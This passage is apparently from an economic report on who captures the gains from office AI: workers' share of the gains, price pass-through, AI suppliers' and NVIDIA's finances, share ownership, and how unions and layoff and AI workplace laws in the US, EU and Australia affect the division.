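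They then followed output, employment and wages from 2017 to 2024, using employment records that cover more than 95% of US employers. They compared whether an industry grew faster in states where its staff were more exposed to AI. Their method removes the effects of anything that affected a whole state in a particular year, such as a boom in Texas, and anything that affected an industry in every state, such as a change in the oil price.

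In an article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, Makridis and Johnston report the results by 2024 for an increase of one standard deviation in exposure, roughly the typical difference from the average. Output was about 10% higher, employment 3.9% higher and the total wage bill 4.8% higher. They take wages to be about 60% of output, so workers' part of each additional dollar was

0.60 × 4.8% ÷ 10% = 0.29

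or 29 cents. The table shows the same calculation for an industry that produces $100m.

| $m | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100.0 | 110.0 | +10.0 |
| Wages | 60.0 | 62.9 | +2.9 |
| Everything else | 40.0 | 47.1 | +7.1 |
| Labour share | 60% | 57.2% | −2.8 points |

Makridis and Johnston write that exposure lowers the labour share by "five percentage points", but their figures imply 2.8 points. They seem to have subtracted 10% from 4.8%. The difference is a fall of about 5% relative to the share's original size, from 60% to 57.2%. A fall of five percentage points would take it to 55%.

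The working paper's abstract gives a smaller increase in output, 7%, but doesn't specify the years. This may be an average over the years since 2021, while the 10% is the increase by 2024. If the 7% covered the same period as the 4.8% rise in wages, workers' part would be 41 cents. The article presents its 10% and 4.8% together, so 29 cents is the more consistent result.

Most of the 29 cents paid for additional jobs rather than raises. At the old average wage, 3.9% more employees would account for about 23 cents, which leaves less than 6 cents for higher average pay. Pay per employee rose by 0.9% and output per employee by 5.9%, a ratio at the upper end of what Card and colleagues found in earlier studies of how companies share their gains. Workers also received about 30 cents per dollar from the valuable patents that Kline and colleagues studied, but all of it came as higher pay.

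Owners may not have received all of the other 71 cents, which Makridis and Johnston call profit. As in the national figures, this part also includes items such as depreciation and taxes on production. Some of it may not be income, because the study measures real output, which is adjusted for prices. If an industry produces 10% more in one state but charges local customers 2% less, its income grows by only 7.8%. In that case, workers would have received about 37 cents of each additional dollar of income.

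### Automating uses, wages and job changes

The effects depended on whether AI could do the work alone. Where it probably needed a person to work with it, employment rose by about 4% and wages rose too. Where it could do tasks independently, employment did not clearly change, and Makridis and Johnston report that total wages fell slightly. The 29 cents is an average over both kinds of work, so for back-office tasks that AI can do without help, such as matching standard invoices, workers probably received less and may have received nothing.

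They checked the wage results using data on individuals from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. By 2023–2024, one standard deviation more exposure was associated with 1.0–1.1% higher hourly wages. College graduates gained 1.4%, compared with 0.46% for other workers, and people aged 22–30 gained more than older workers. Azar and colleagues found that starting pay fell in exposed occupations. Both findings can be true, since an industry can raise its average wage by hiring more engineers while offering new clerks less than before.

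Makridis and Johnston found a much larger wage effect when they did not restrict the comparison to people in the same occupation. They conclude that many workers gained by moving to better-paid occupations. But the survey covers different people each year, so it can't show that a clerk became an engineer. An industry that hired more engineers from elsewhere would produce the same result, even if none of its clerks earned more.

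The additional jobs appeared mainly in states where workers changed jobs often before AI. In states with little turnover, exposure had almost no effect on employment and a smaller effect on wages. Makridis and Johnston argue that workers share in the gains by moving to growing companies and new kinds of work, and that licensing rules and other barriers to such moves leave more of the gain with owners. The pattern fits the task model, in which displaced workers lose least when they can easily move to other work. It would also appear if companies moved office jobs to high-turnover states during the pandemic for reasons unrelated to AI.

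### Was it AI or the pandemic?

The study's most serious weakness is that the effects it finds begin in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Makridis and Johnston reply that companies already had AI tools such as GitHub Copilot for programming and Jasper for marketing text, and that venture capital investment in AI start-ups rose by 139% that year. But investment reflects what investors expected rather than how much work was done with the tools, and Copilot was available only as a limited preview in 2021.

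The estimated effect is also very large for such an early period. The 5.9% rise in output per employee is an average over companies that did and didn't use AI, yet it exceeds the 4% that Aldasoro and colleagues estimated for European companies that had adopted it. It is also far above the 0.29% that executives reported to Yotzov and colleagues.

The pandemic is a plausible alternative cause. People in jobs exposed to AI can often work from home, and demand for online services grew quickly. The study accounts for a nationwide retail boom, but retail jobs differ between states. Many retail employees in a state with an online retailer's headquarters are programmers and buyers, while in another state nearly all of them may work in shops. If online retail grew at the expense of shops, output would have risen most where exposure was high, even if nobody had used AI.

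Brynjolfsson and colleagues found something similar in young people's employment, which boomed in exposed occupations during the pandemic. The AI explanation would be more convincing with evidence that exposed industries grew fastest where companies actually bought AI tools. Data on exposure alone can't show this, because a bank that bans chatbots has the same exposure as a bank that gives one to every clerk.

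Even if AI caused the whole effect, nobody could use it to calculate how much AI has lowered the national labour share. Like the Danish comparison of users with non-users, the study can't detect an effect that everyone shares. It also doesn't follow workers who move between industries, so exposed industries may have grown by taking staff and customers from others.

The data end in 2024, so they can't explain the steep fall of early 2026 either. The article also leaves open whether companies will keep the gain, since competition may later force them to pass more of it on.

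### AI patents and the labour share in Europe

European data from a much earlier period also link AI to a lower labour share. In *Unslicing the pie*, Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2024) compared the number of AI patents in European regions with workers' share of regional GDP, mostly between 2001 and 2017. Doubling a region's AI patents lowered its labour share by 0.7–1.6%, or 0.4–0.8 percentage points from the average of 52%. They estimate that AI lowered the average share by 0.20–0.46 percentage points in total.

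The study used two methods. One related changes in the labour share to AI patents, adjusting for other technology, investment, the mix of industries, population and market concentration. The other compared how the labour share changed after a region's first AI patent with how it changed in regions that had no AI patents during the period. The second method gives stronger evidence of a causal effect. But regions that invent AI, such as those with large technology companies and universities, may differ from the others in ways that also change over time.

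The labour share fell more for workers with medium and high levels of education than for those with little. Minniti and colleagues attribute this mainly to lower relative wages. In the abstract they also mention worse employment for highly educated workers, but in the introduction they report no relationship between AI patents and these workers' share of employment. Employment grew for workers with little education, which partly offset the fall in their relative wages.

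Patents measure where people invent AI rather than where companies use it. A software company in Munich may patent an AI system that replaces clerks in Kraków. The profits from the patent would lower the labour share in Munich, and the clerks' lost pay would lower it in Kraków, but Kraków would have no patent to explain the fall. The study also ends before offices started using language models.

The European and US estimates point in the same direction, but their sizes aren't comparable because they measure different things. Minniti and colleagues estimate a total effect, which can be compared with the long decline in the US labour share. That share fell by 6.4 points between its 1990s average and early 2025, about fourteen times the largest effect they attribute to AI in Europe.

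## How much goes to customers and AI suppliers, and who are the owners?

Companies keep what they save with AI until competition forces them to lower their prices, and that usually happens only once their rivals have the same saving. A textbook model of competition between a few companies, named after the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot, puts numbers on this. Suppose n companies sell the same product, demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and AI saves m of the companies an amount s on each unit. Then

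fall in price = s × m ÷ (n + 1)

If four companies process payrolls for other businesses and AI saves one of them $1 per payslip, the price of a payslip falls by 20 cents. If AI saves all four companies $1, the price falls by a total of 80 cents. With twenty companies that all save $1, it falls by 95 cents.

The formula covers only costs that grow with sales, and much back-office work is overhead. An insurer that sells more policies needs more claims handlers, but its monthly accounts cost about the same to prepare however many it sells. Preparing the accounts more cheaply doesn't change the insurer's most profitable price, so its owners keep the saving until it attracts new competitors, which can take years.

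Contracts also delay when customers receive their share of the savings. If a third of an outsourcing company's contracts come up for renewal each year, and customers who renew get 80% of what AI saves, then customers as a group get 27% of the saving after one year and 80% after three.

Adoption is also uneven. *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, a European Central Bank paper by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, reports on a survey of about 6,000 companies in December 2025. About 70% used AI, but only 7% described their use as significant. About 80% underestimated how many of their competitors had invested in AI. When the researchers told a random half of the companies the true figure, those companies planned to put almost two percentage points more of their investment into AI. Competitive pressure may therefore grow as companies learn what their rivals are doing.

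### Prices at companies that use AI

In the same survey, companies that made significant use of AI expected their selling prices to rise by about 0.85 percentage points more over the next year than non-users did, but their wage expectations did not differ from those of non-users. Lighter users expected about the same price rises as non-users. For a company with $100m of revenue, an extra 0.85 points would bring in $850,000 a year, all of which would go to the owners if nothing else changed.

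But other things probably changed. Significant users were also 17 percentage points more likely than non-users to expect growing sales, and a company with strong demand can both raise its prices and afford more AI. Ferrando and colleagues adjust for size, sector and country, but that doesn't remove differences in demand. They also suggest that some companies may charge more because AI has improved their product. A bookkeeping firm that answers questions in an hour instead of two days can raise its fee and still leave its customers better off.

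Like the Danish pay study, the comparison also misses any effect that AI has on both users and non-users. For example, a bookkeeping firm that charges less because of AI may force rivals without AI to hold down their prices too. And the comparison relies only on expectations. Ropele and Tagliabracci found the opposite pattern among the Italian companies they studied, where AI users planned smaller price rises than non-users.

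Actual prices would be better evidence. A researcher could compare what outsourcing companies charged per invoice or claim before and after they adopted AI, for work of the same quality. But outsourcing contracts are usually confidential, and good price evidence is scarce.

National figures suggest that US companies have recently passed on little of their savings to customers, whatever the source, since their profit per unit of output has grown much faster than their labour cost. Goldman Sachs economist Abhay Duggirala found a similar pattern over a longer period and named rising markups as one of the main reasons labour's share has fallen since the 1990s, according to *Goldman says the economy is rewarding capital ownership over labor* (Lichtenberg, 2026). A markup is the gap between price and cost, so it grows when costs fall but prices don't. Neither finding isolates the effect of AI,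 but both are evidence against the assumption that customers will soon receive most of the gain.

### One dollar of AI spending

Most adopters rent AI, so part of the pay that clerks lose becomes revenue for an AI company. Little of that revenue is profit yet. Anthropic had revenue of $16,956m in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567m, as Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports from the company's share-sale prospectus. It spent $9,863m on computing and infrastructure, according to Sacra, a research company. A dollar from a customer was therefore divided roughly like this:

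| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | Cents per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|
| Computing and infrastructure | 58 |
| Staff, marketing and all other costs | 33 |
| Charge for matching employees' donations to charity | 12 |
| Operating loss, which investors cover | −3 |

The 58 cents include more than the cost of serving customers, so the other 42 are not Anthropic's profit margin on each request. The 33 cents include the pay of Anthropic's own staff, so some of a clerk's lost pay goes to engineers instead of owners. They also include the commissions that cloud companies take. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that when a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Microsoft or Google, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and records the cloud company's cut as a marketing cost.

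Most of the computing money goes to companies that run data centres. They spend it on electricity, staff, buildings and above all equipment: chips and other gear make up about 80% of a data centre's cost, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. NVIDIA, which dominates the market for AI chips, had operating income of $77.5bn on revenue of $115.8bn in the quarter to late October 2026, or 67 cents per dollar. Its profit from the customer's original dollar is therefore

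0.58 × a × 0.80 × b × 0.67

Here a is the fraction of the computing bill that pays for building and equipping data centres, and the rest covers running costs and the cloud company's profit. The fraction of equipment spending that goes to NVIDIA is b. NVIDIA would earn at most 31 cents, if a and b were both 1. The true figure must be lower, partly because Anthropic also uses Google's and Amazon's own chips, as *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) describes. With invented values of 0.6 for a and 0.75 for b, NVIDIA would earn 14 cents.

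In the first case, the invented clerks' company pays $400,000 a year for its AI contract. At these rates, about $233,000 of that pays for computing, and $56,000 becomes NVIDIA's operating profit. The company's owners gain $580,000 before tax, roughly ten times NVIDIA's profit.

### Revenue is not profit

The table compares three suppliers. OpenAI's figures come from Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) and 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

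| Latest quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0bn | $10.0bn | $115.8bn |
| Growth on previous quarter | 47% | almost 50% | 20% |
| Operating result | −$0.6bn | −$10.9bn, before share-based pay | +$77.5bn |
| Result per dollar of revenue | −3 cents | −$1.09 | +67 cents |

Anthropic's operating margin is higher when share-based pay and the donation charge are excluded. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts this adjusted margin at 15%, down from 19% in the previous quarter. But giving shares to staff is still a real cost to the other owners, because it reduces their stake in the company.

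Excluding $2.6bn of share-based pay, OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it received. Its investors are in effect subsidising its customers. A company that replaces clerks with OpenAI's models gets part of its saving from those investors, and could lose that part if OpenAI raises prices to become profitable.

NVIDIA's profit after tax, $65.3bn, was more than twice the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, so most of that profit can't have come from what those two companies' customers pay. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), $60.1bn of NVIDIA's revenue came from hyperscale customers, the giant cloud and internet companies. These companies can buy chips with income from their other businesses or with borrowed money, expecting AI to earn more later. So NVIDIA's profit is a poor measure of the wages that AI has already saved.

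Owners can also gain from a company that reports a loss. Anthropic's net loss for the quarter was $23.3bn, and about $21.9bn of that came from the rising value of its convertible notes and similar financing. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can turn into shares. When the shares become more valuable, so does the note, and accountants record the increase as a loss for the company even though the lenders have gained. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA are among Anthropic's backers, according to Fortune (2026), so some of the companies that sell it chips and computing also gain when its value rises.

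### Cheaper AI, larger bills

The price of AI is falling. Nolan reports that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600m of revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, or about 3.4% of what it would otherwise have earned. OpenAI has also lowered prices to win business customers, according to 金融界.

Lower prices haven't reduced what customers spend, because they use far more. If the price of a task halves and a company runs three times as many, the supplier's revenue from that company rises by 50%. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47% in the same quarter. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers it had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Spending on AI per developer also rose sharply at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

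Suppliers may also take a larger share of the gain, depending on how much the extra use is worth. If a customer spends twice as much on AI and saves three times as much, it keeps a larger share of the savings than before.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what AI suppliers can charge. Several cloud companies can offer the same open model, so competition pushes its price towards the cost of computing. Many standard back-office tasks, such as matching invoices, don't need the strongest model, so an open one may be enough. In the "costlier AI" case, the supplier raised its fee to $0.9m. If the clerks' company could run an open model for $0.5m, including engineers to maintain it, the supplier would have to stay near that price or lose the contract.

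Open models need chips too, so they do less to limit chip makers' profits. NVIDIA's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 74.8%. It expects 71–72% next quarter, which is still very high.

Owners of computing capacity are also profiting from scarcity. Anthropic attributed its operating loss mainly to the donation charge and to $5.0bn of computing rented at short notice, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under long contracts. The task model predicts this when extra capital is hard to get. More data centres should eventually bring these prices down.

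For now, cloud companies can pass much of the risk to customers such as Anthropic. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895bn, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That total equals about 13 years of revenue at its latest quarterly rate. Tully examined seven of its contracts, worth $630bn, and found that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of them by value. If AI saves businesses less than they hope, Anthropic's owners will take the first loss.

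In a July 2026 speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr described two extremes. AI could become a cheap commodity that small businesses use as easily as large ones, or a few companies could dominate and most of the returns could go to their owners. Barr said the second is possible because companies with more data and computing power build better models, and because AI speeds up the development of new AI, which may help the leaders stay ahead. He did not predict either outcome. The price cuts and losses of 2026 look more like competition between model companies than domination by one, but companies also cut prices to win a market they hope to control later.

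### Who the owners are

Some of the income that official figures assign to owners is really pay. Duggirala estimates that about 40% of the 7.5-point fall in the US labour share since the 1990s comes from how the government measures it. One cause is depreciation. Another is that many business owners now report as profit what they used to report as salary. A third is share-based pay, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts only when employees gain control of the shares or use their options. If an engineer receives $200,000 of shares that vest in four years, none of it counts as pay this year. Back-office clerks rarely receive much of their pay this way.

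Duggirala considers the other 60% of the fall, about 4.5 points, a real shift from workers to owners, and attributes it mainly to higher markups, automation and weaker bargaining power. Most of the benefit goes to wealthy households. Barr reported that the richest tenth of US households hold 59% of all wealth, while the bottom half hold less than 3%. Shares are much more concentrated than total wealth, which includes the homes that many middle-income families own. In recent years, the richest tenth have held close to nine tenths of shares and mutual funds, and the bottom half about 1%, according to the Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts.

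Pension funds spread ownership more widely, but less than their size suggests. The Tax Policy Center, a US research group, estimated that retirement accounts held about 30% of US corporate shares in 2019. People with high salaries tend to have the largest accounts. In a traditional pension, the employer promises a fixed monthly amount, so higher share prices may reduce what the employer has to contribute without raising anyone's pension.

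The same group estimated that foreign investors held about 40%. If that is still roughly right, about 40 cents of each additional dollar of US after-tax profit belongs to people and institutions abroad, such as Norwegian pensioners and Gulf governments. American investors also own foreign shares, so they receive part of what European or Asian companies save.

### Can shares replace a raise?

In the Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, 58% of US families owned shares, including those in funds and retirement accounts. The median holding among these families was about $52,000. Suppose a bookkeeper who earns the median $50,670 has shares worth that much and misses a 3% raise, or $1,520 a year. To make up for it, the shares would have to earn

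$1,520 ÷ $52,000 = 2.9%

a year on top of their normal return, for as long as the bookkeeper would have received the raise. If the shares have doubled in value since 2022, they would need an extra 1.5% a year. A family with $2m of shares could make up the same $1,520 with less than 0.1%. For the 42% of families without shares, no return would be high enough.

Shares rise in value when profits grow at workers' expense, so the bookkeeper recovers some of the lost pay. If 1% of national income moved from pay to after-tax profit, average pay would be about 2% lower, because employees received 49.6% of that income in the third quarter of 2026. The bookkeeper would lose $1,020. After-tax profits were about 12.4% of GDP, so they would rise by about 8%. If companies earn 4% of their share value a year, the bookkeeper's part of the profits, from $52,000 of shares, would grow from $2,080 to about $2,250.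 That gain of less than $170 is about a sixth of the lost pay. The bookkeeper would need roughly $320,000 of shares to break even.

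## What can unions, regulation and standards change?

Few clerks own enough shares to make up for lost pay, so most can gain from AI only through higher pay, shorter hours, more job security or a payment when they leave. Unions bargain over all of these. Most new laws on AI at work instead require employers to disclose information or to have a person check decisions.

A union can directly change how the gain is divided. At the invented company, giving the 80 remaining clerks a 10% raise instead of 5% moved $0.32m a year from owners to clerks, with the same AI and the same 20 job losses.

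A promise of no forced redundancies mainly slows automation. Suppose a company may shrink its staff only as people quit, and 10% of its clerks quit each year. Going from 100 clerks to 80 then takes just over two years and adds about $1.6m in wages, a one-time cost equal to one year's payroll saving. Afterwards the owners have the same annual gain as if they had dismissed twenty people on the first day. The promise protects the current clerks, but not the people the company would otherwise have hired.

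### How 45 jobs survived at Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles. Of these, 45 were call-handling roles that it planned to replace with an AI voice bot, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said the bot was reducing the number of calls staff had to answer. Union members said calls were rising and managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones, according to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*.

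The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The bank reversed its decision in August, with another hearing due on the 25th. It told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that its assessment of the 45 jobs had been incomplete and that "this error meant the roles were not redundant". The staff could stay in their roles, move to another role in the bank or leave with a redundancy payment.

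Under Australian law, a dismissal is a genuine redundancy only if the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job. Evidence that call volumes were rising therefore weakened the bank's legal position as well as its business case.

Both sides confirm the reversal. The union credits weeks of pressure and the tribunal case, while the bank says it was correcting its own mistake. Both may be right, since the bank might not have found the mistake if its staff had not disputed the call figures.

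The union saved 45 jobs, about 2% of the bank's 2,400 contact-centre staff, but the AI apparently had not reduced the work, so there was little or no productivity gain to divide. If the bot had taken over the calls, the argument that the bank still needed the staff would have failed.

The bank has since made much larger cuts. By September 2026 the union had counted more than 1,000 jobs cut that year, after the bank made a record annual profit of A$11bn, according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026). The bank said more than 500 affected staff had moved into other roles, so fewer people lost their employment than the number of jobs cut. It attributed the latest cuts to changes in customer needs, technology and ways of working, not to AI alone.

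Australia's other large banks have been cutting jobs too. The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) reports that the four largest have cut or plan to cut about 6,000 jobs since September 2025. A parliamentary committee called all four chief executives to hearings in November 2026. NAB, one of the four, had announced 1,500 layoffs before Christmas, many of them in technology, risk and compliance, but postponed them to late January, which gave staff a few more weeks' pay.

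### What the bank's staff asked for

Commonwealth Bank's employees negotiated a new collective agreement during these cuts. The Finance Sector Union's *Commonwealth Bank* (2026) lists the union's demands and the main terms of the deal that staff voted on from 12 to 17 November.

| Subject | Union's demand | Main terms of the proposed deal |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 5% a year, or inflation if higher | Guaranteed raise for everyone in the first year; indexed pay bands |
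| Job security | No forced redundancies because of AI; no further offshoring | None announced |
| Retraining | Six months to retrain and move to another role; training in paid time | A provision on workforce change, support and reskilling |
| Notice and consultation | Consultation before any definite decision, and on planned uses of AI | An AI committee |

The union says the bank had first offered some staff no guaranteed raise and others a total of 2.5% over three years. The bank then improved its offer twice. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations reports an average raise of 3.9% a year in collective agreements current at the end of 2025. After three years, a salary of A$100,000 would be A$2,500 higher with a total raise of 2.5%, about A$12,200 higher with 3.9% a year, and about A$15,800 higher with the union's 5% a year.

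The pay terms are the part of the deal most certain to change who gets the money, and they don't mention AI. This helps the union because it can bargain over total pay without proving how much profit came from AI, which company accounts rarely show.

An AI committee may give staff earlier warning of plans and a chance to challenge weak ones, as they did with the voice bot. But unless the committee can delay or block a plan, it mostly keeps staff informed.

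Commonwealth Bank and the union started far apart on retraining. The bank's *Future workforce* (2026) offers staff whose jobs change a voluntary four-week placement in a suitable vacant role, while the union wanted six months. The bank has budgeted A$90m for its whole workforce programme, less than 1% of one year's profit.

The union's earlier agreement with the pension fund Cbus, reached in 2024, was more specific about procedure. According to the Finance Sector Union's *A gold standard*, it defines AI, requires the fund to consult staff about changes that AI causes, and adds five days of consultation when AI affects a role. The union called it the first of its kind at any Australian finance employer. The extra consultation can delay a job cut, but it doesn't entitle workers to a share of the savings.

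### Does representation raise pay or slow investment?

Most evidence on how unions affect pay predates office AI. *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (Farber, Herbst, Kuziemko and Naidu, 2021) found that US union members have earned roughly 10–20% more than similar non-members for most of the time since the 1930s. But unions may have organised at companies that would have paid well anyway. *Economic Impacts of New Unionization on Private Sector Employers* (DiNardo and Lee, 2004) reduced this problem by comparing workplaces where a union narrowly won a recognition vote with workplaces where it narrowly lost. Pay afterwards was almost the same in both groups. However, a union that nearly half the staff voted against may have little bargaining power, so the result doesn't rule out larger gains from strong unions.

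Economists worry that strong unions discourage investment, a problem they call hold-up. Suppose a company spends $1.0m building an AI system that will save $1.3m. Once it has spent the money, the union demands half the saving. The company would keep $0.65m, less than it spent, so if it expects the demand, it won't build the system.

This argument is weaker when the company rents its AI. The clerks' company pays its supplier $0.4m a year and can cancel the contract, so a union that demanded too much would lose its share of the saving too. The two sides would bargain over the $1.2m left after the fee. But the company can't recover what it spends on redesigning procedures and training staff, so some of the problem remains.

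Many German companies must give workers seats on the supervisory board, and a change in the law made it possible to test both effects. Before August 1994, stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees had to give workers a third of the seats. Parliament then ended the requirement for newly founded corporations but kept it for older ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compared corporations founded shortly before the change with those founded shortly after.

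Workers' board seats had no detectable effect on wages, on how much of a company's extra income reached workers, or on the labour share. They did not reduce investment, and if anything companies with worker directors built up more capital. One likely reason is that shareholders' representatives still held two thirds of the votes. The study covers small and medium corporations, so it doesn't test the near-equal representation that German law requires above 2,000 employees.

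*Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?* (Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues, 2020) found that people in Norway earn more at companies with worker directors, but mainly because those companies are larger and more often unionised. Board seats alone are therefore a weak way to move AI gains to workers.

German works councils have stronger rights over office technology. Employees at a workplace elect the council, which is legally separate from a union and normally can't bargain over basic pay. But the employer needs its agreement to introduce technology that can monitor staff. When a large enough restructuring eliminates jobs, the council can also force the employer to agree to a "social plan", which usually includes severance pay.

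A common formula in these plans is half a month's salary for each year of service. A clerk with ten years' service would get five months' pay. Davis and von Wachter found that dismissed workers lose 1.4 years' earnings when unemployment is low, so this would cover about 30% of the loss. The payment gives part of the gain to the workers who leave, who would not benefit from a raise for the remaining staff.

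The evidence on whether works councils slow new technology is mixed. Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2019) found that German workplaces with a council were less well equipped with digital technology, except where many jobs were physically demanding, which few back-office jobs are. *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) found that European workplaces with employee representatives made more use of advanced technology. Both results are correlations, and neither study covers language models.

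US office workers rarely have any of these arrangements. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, about 6% of private-sector employees belonged to a union in 2024, and fewer than 2% did in finance and insurance. A US employer with no union generally has no federal duty to consult its staff about automation. In Australia, collective agreements covered 34.6% of employees in May 2025.

In countries like Denmark, where most workers have collective agreements, a raise for a whole occupation goes to both AI users and non-users. Humlum and Vestergaard's comparison of the two groups would therefore have missed such a raise.

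### Layoff notices and the missing AI layoffs

SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* explains that US federal law requires employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of a layoff that affects at least 50 people at one site. New York's law applies to employers with at least 50 employees and covers layoffs of as few as 25 people. The invented company cuts 20 of its 100 clerks, so it would not have to give notice under either law.

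Advance notice of a layoff lets people look for a job while they still have one. An employer that fails to give it can owe each worker up to 60 days' pay, about $8,300 for a bookkeeper on the median salary. That is around 12% of the $71,000 such a bookkeeper might lose over the following years, and an employer that gives notice on time doesn't owe it.

Since March 2025, New York has asked employers filing layoff notices whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. A little more than a year later, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had attributed the layoffs to AI or automation, according to the National Law Review. Employers attributed just under 5% of the 2025 job cuts in Challenger's national count to AI. At that rate, about eight of the 160 companies would have answered yes. The comparison is rough because Challenger counts jobs rather than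 employers.

Companies have little reason to tick the box. Those that do must name the technology and may attract bad publicity, while the state would struggle to prove that an employer was wrong to leave it empty. AI may also have rarely caused layoffs large enough to require a notice. ADP's payroll data suggest that young people lost ground mainly through reduced hiring, and employers don't have to file anything when they hire less. The empty boxes are therefore weak evidence that AI isn't replacing office workers.

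California asks employers a narrower question about AI than New York does. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 951, which requires layoff notices to include information about AI when the technology "wholly or substantially" causes the job losses, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Employers can more easily deny that AI was a substantial cause than that it contributed at all, and none had admitted its role in response to New York's broader question. The law does not change the size of layoff that requires a notice, the 60-day period or the penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. California laws signed in September normally take effect the following January.

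Newsom's executive order of 21 May 2026 puts no immediate duties on private employers but orders state agencies to review policies and report back, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The agencies' recommendations could include severance pay and union contracts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Targets AI Job Displacement in Seeking Agency Proposals* (2026). Required severance would move part of the savings from automation to the people who lose their jobs, but the order only makes it an option for study.

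A U.S. bill, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), would create a national count of layoffs caused by AI. Large employers and federal agencies would have to report these layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would publish the results, according to *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025). Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the bill on 5 November 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee.

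The bill's main advantage over a layoff notice is that it also covers vacancies a company leaves unfilled because of AI, so it could capture the reduced hiring that seems to matter most. But employers would decide which vacancies to attribute to AI, and they might be no more willing to disclose AI's role than employers in New York are.

The bill remains a proposal. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts it among six federal bills introduced in the year to March 2026 that aim to assess or address AI's effects on jobs. In August 2026, the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed only one enacted law among the federal AI bills it follows, and it concerns intimate images published without consent.

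Under the EU directive on collective redundancies, an employer cutting 20 of 100 jobs within a month would have to give notice and also consult workers' representatives, with the aim of agreeing on how to avoid the dismissals or soften their effects. The employer can still go ahead if the talks fail. Consultation mainly slows the cuts, and national rules such as the German social plan determine whether workers also get money.

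### AI that manages workers and AI that replaces them

Many of the rules that mention AI at work cover software that supervises employees, but not software that does their jobs. California's Senate Bill 947 bars employers from disciplining or dismissing someone based solely on an automated system's decision. If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must confirm the decision using other relevant information. This could protect a support agent whose software wrongly recorded long breaks, but it wouldn't protect an agent whose manager replaced them with a chatbot to save money.

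Another law Newsom signed restricts AI surveillance that infers emotions or collects data from the nervous system, and a fourth generally bans surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms. The EU has banned most uses of AI to infer emotions at work since February 2025. These rules limit some ways of making people work harder for the same pay.

The EU's AI Act also classifies AI used to hire, dismiss or monitor workers, or to assign them tasks, as high-risk, and requires employers to inform workers before using it. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. A program that only matches invoices would normally fall outside the high-risk category, even if it eliminated twenty jobs.

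Call centres are an exception because some new rules limit the replacement of human agents. California's Right to Human Customer Service Act requires large businesses to give customers timely access to a human agent during business hours, according to the Communications Workers of America's *CWA Wins Raft of AI Protections in California*. The union is also campaigning for a federal bill with similar provisions, the Keep Call Centers in America Act.

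How many jobs such a law protects depends on how many customers ask for a person. Suppose a company has 100 agents, its AI could handle 90% of calls alone, and 30% of callers insist on a human. The company then has to keep about 30 agents instead of 10. Customers get a choice and about 20 more people keep their jobs, but the owners bear the cost or customers pay higher prices. The law doesn't entitle the remaining agents to higher pay, and the company may be able to move their jobs abroad, for example to Manila.

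New York bars state agencies from using AI in ways that would displace workers or affect existing collective agreements, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *The AI Jobs Panic Is Still Waiting on the Evidence* (2026). The restriction does not apply to private employers, who employ most back-office staff.

| Measure | Status | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| New York's automation question | In use since March 2025 | Disclosure |
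| California's AI information in layoff notices | Signed September 2026 | Disclosure |
| US national count of AI-related job losses | Proposed | Disclosure |
| California's human check on automated dismissals | Signed September 2026 | Protection from wrongful decisions |
| California's right to a human agent | Signed 2026 | Speed of automation |
| New York's limits on state agencies | In force | Speed of automation |
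| EU consultation on collective redundancies | In force | Speed of automation |
| German social plans | In force | Division, through severance |
| Severance pay in California | Under study | Division, if the state adopts it |

### Technical standards cover risk, not pay

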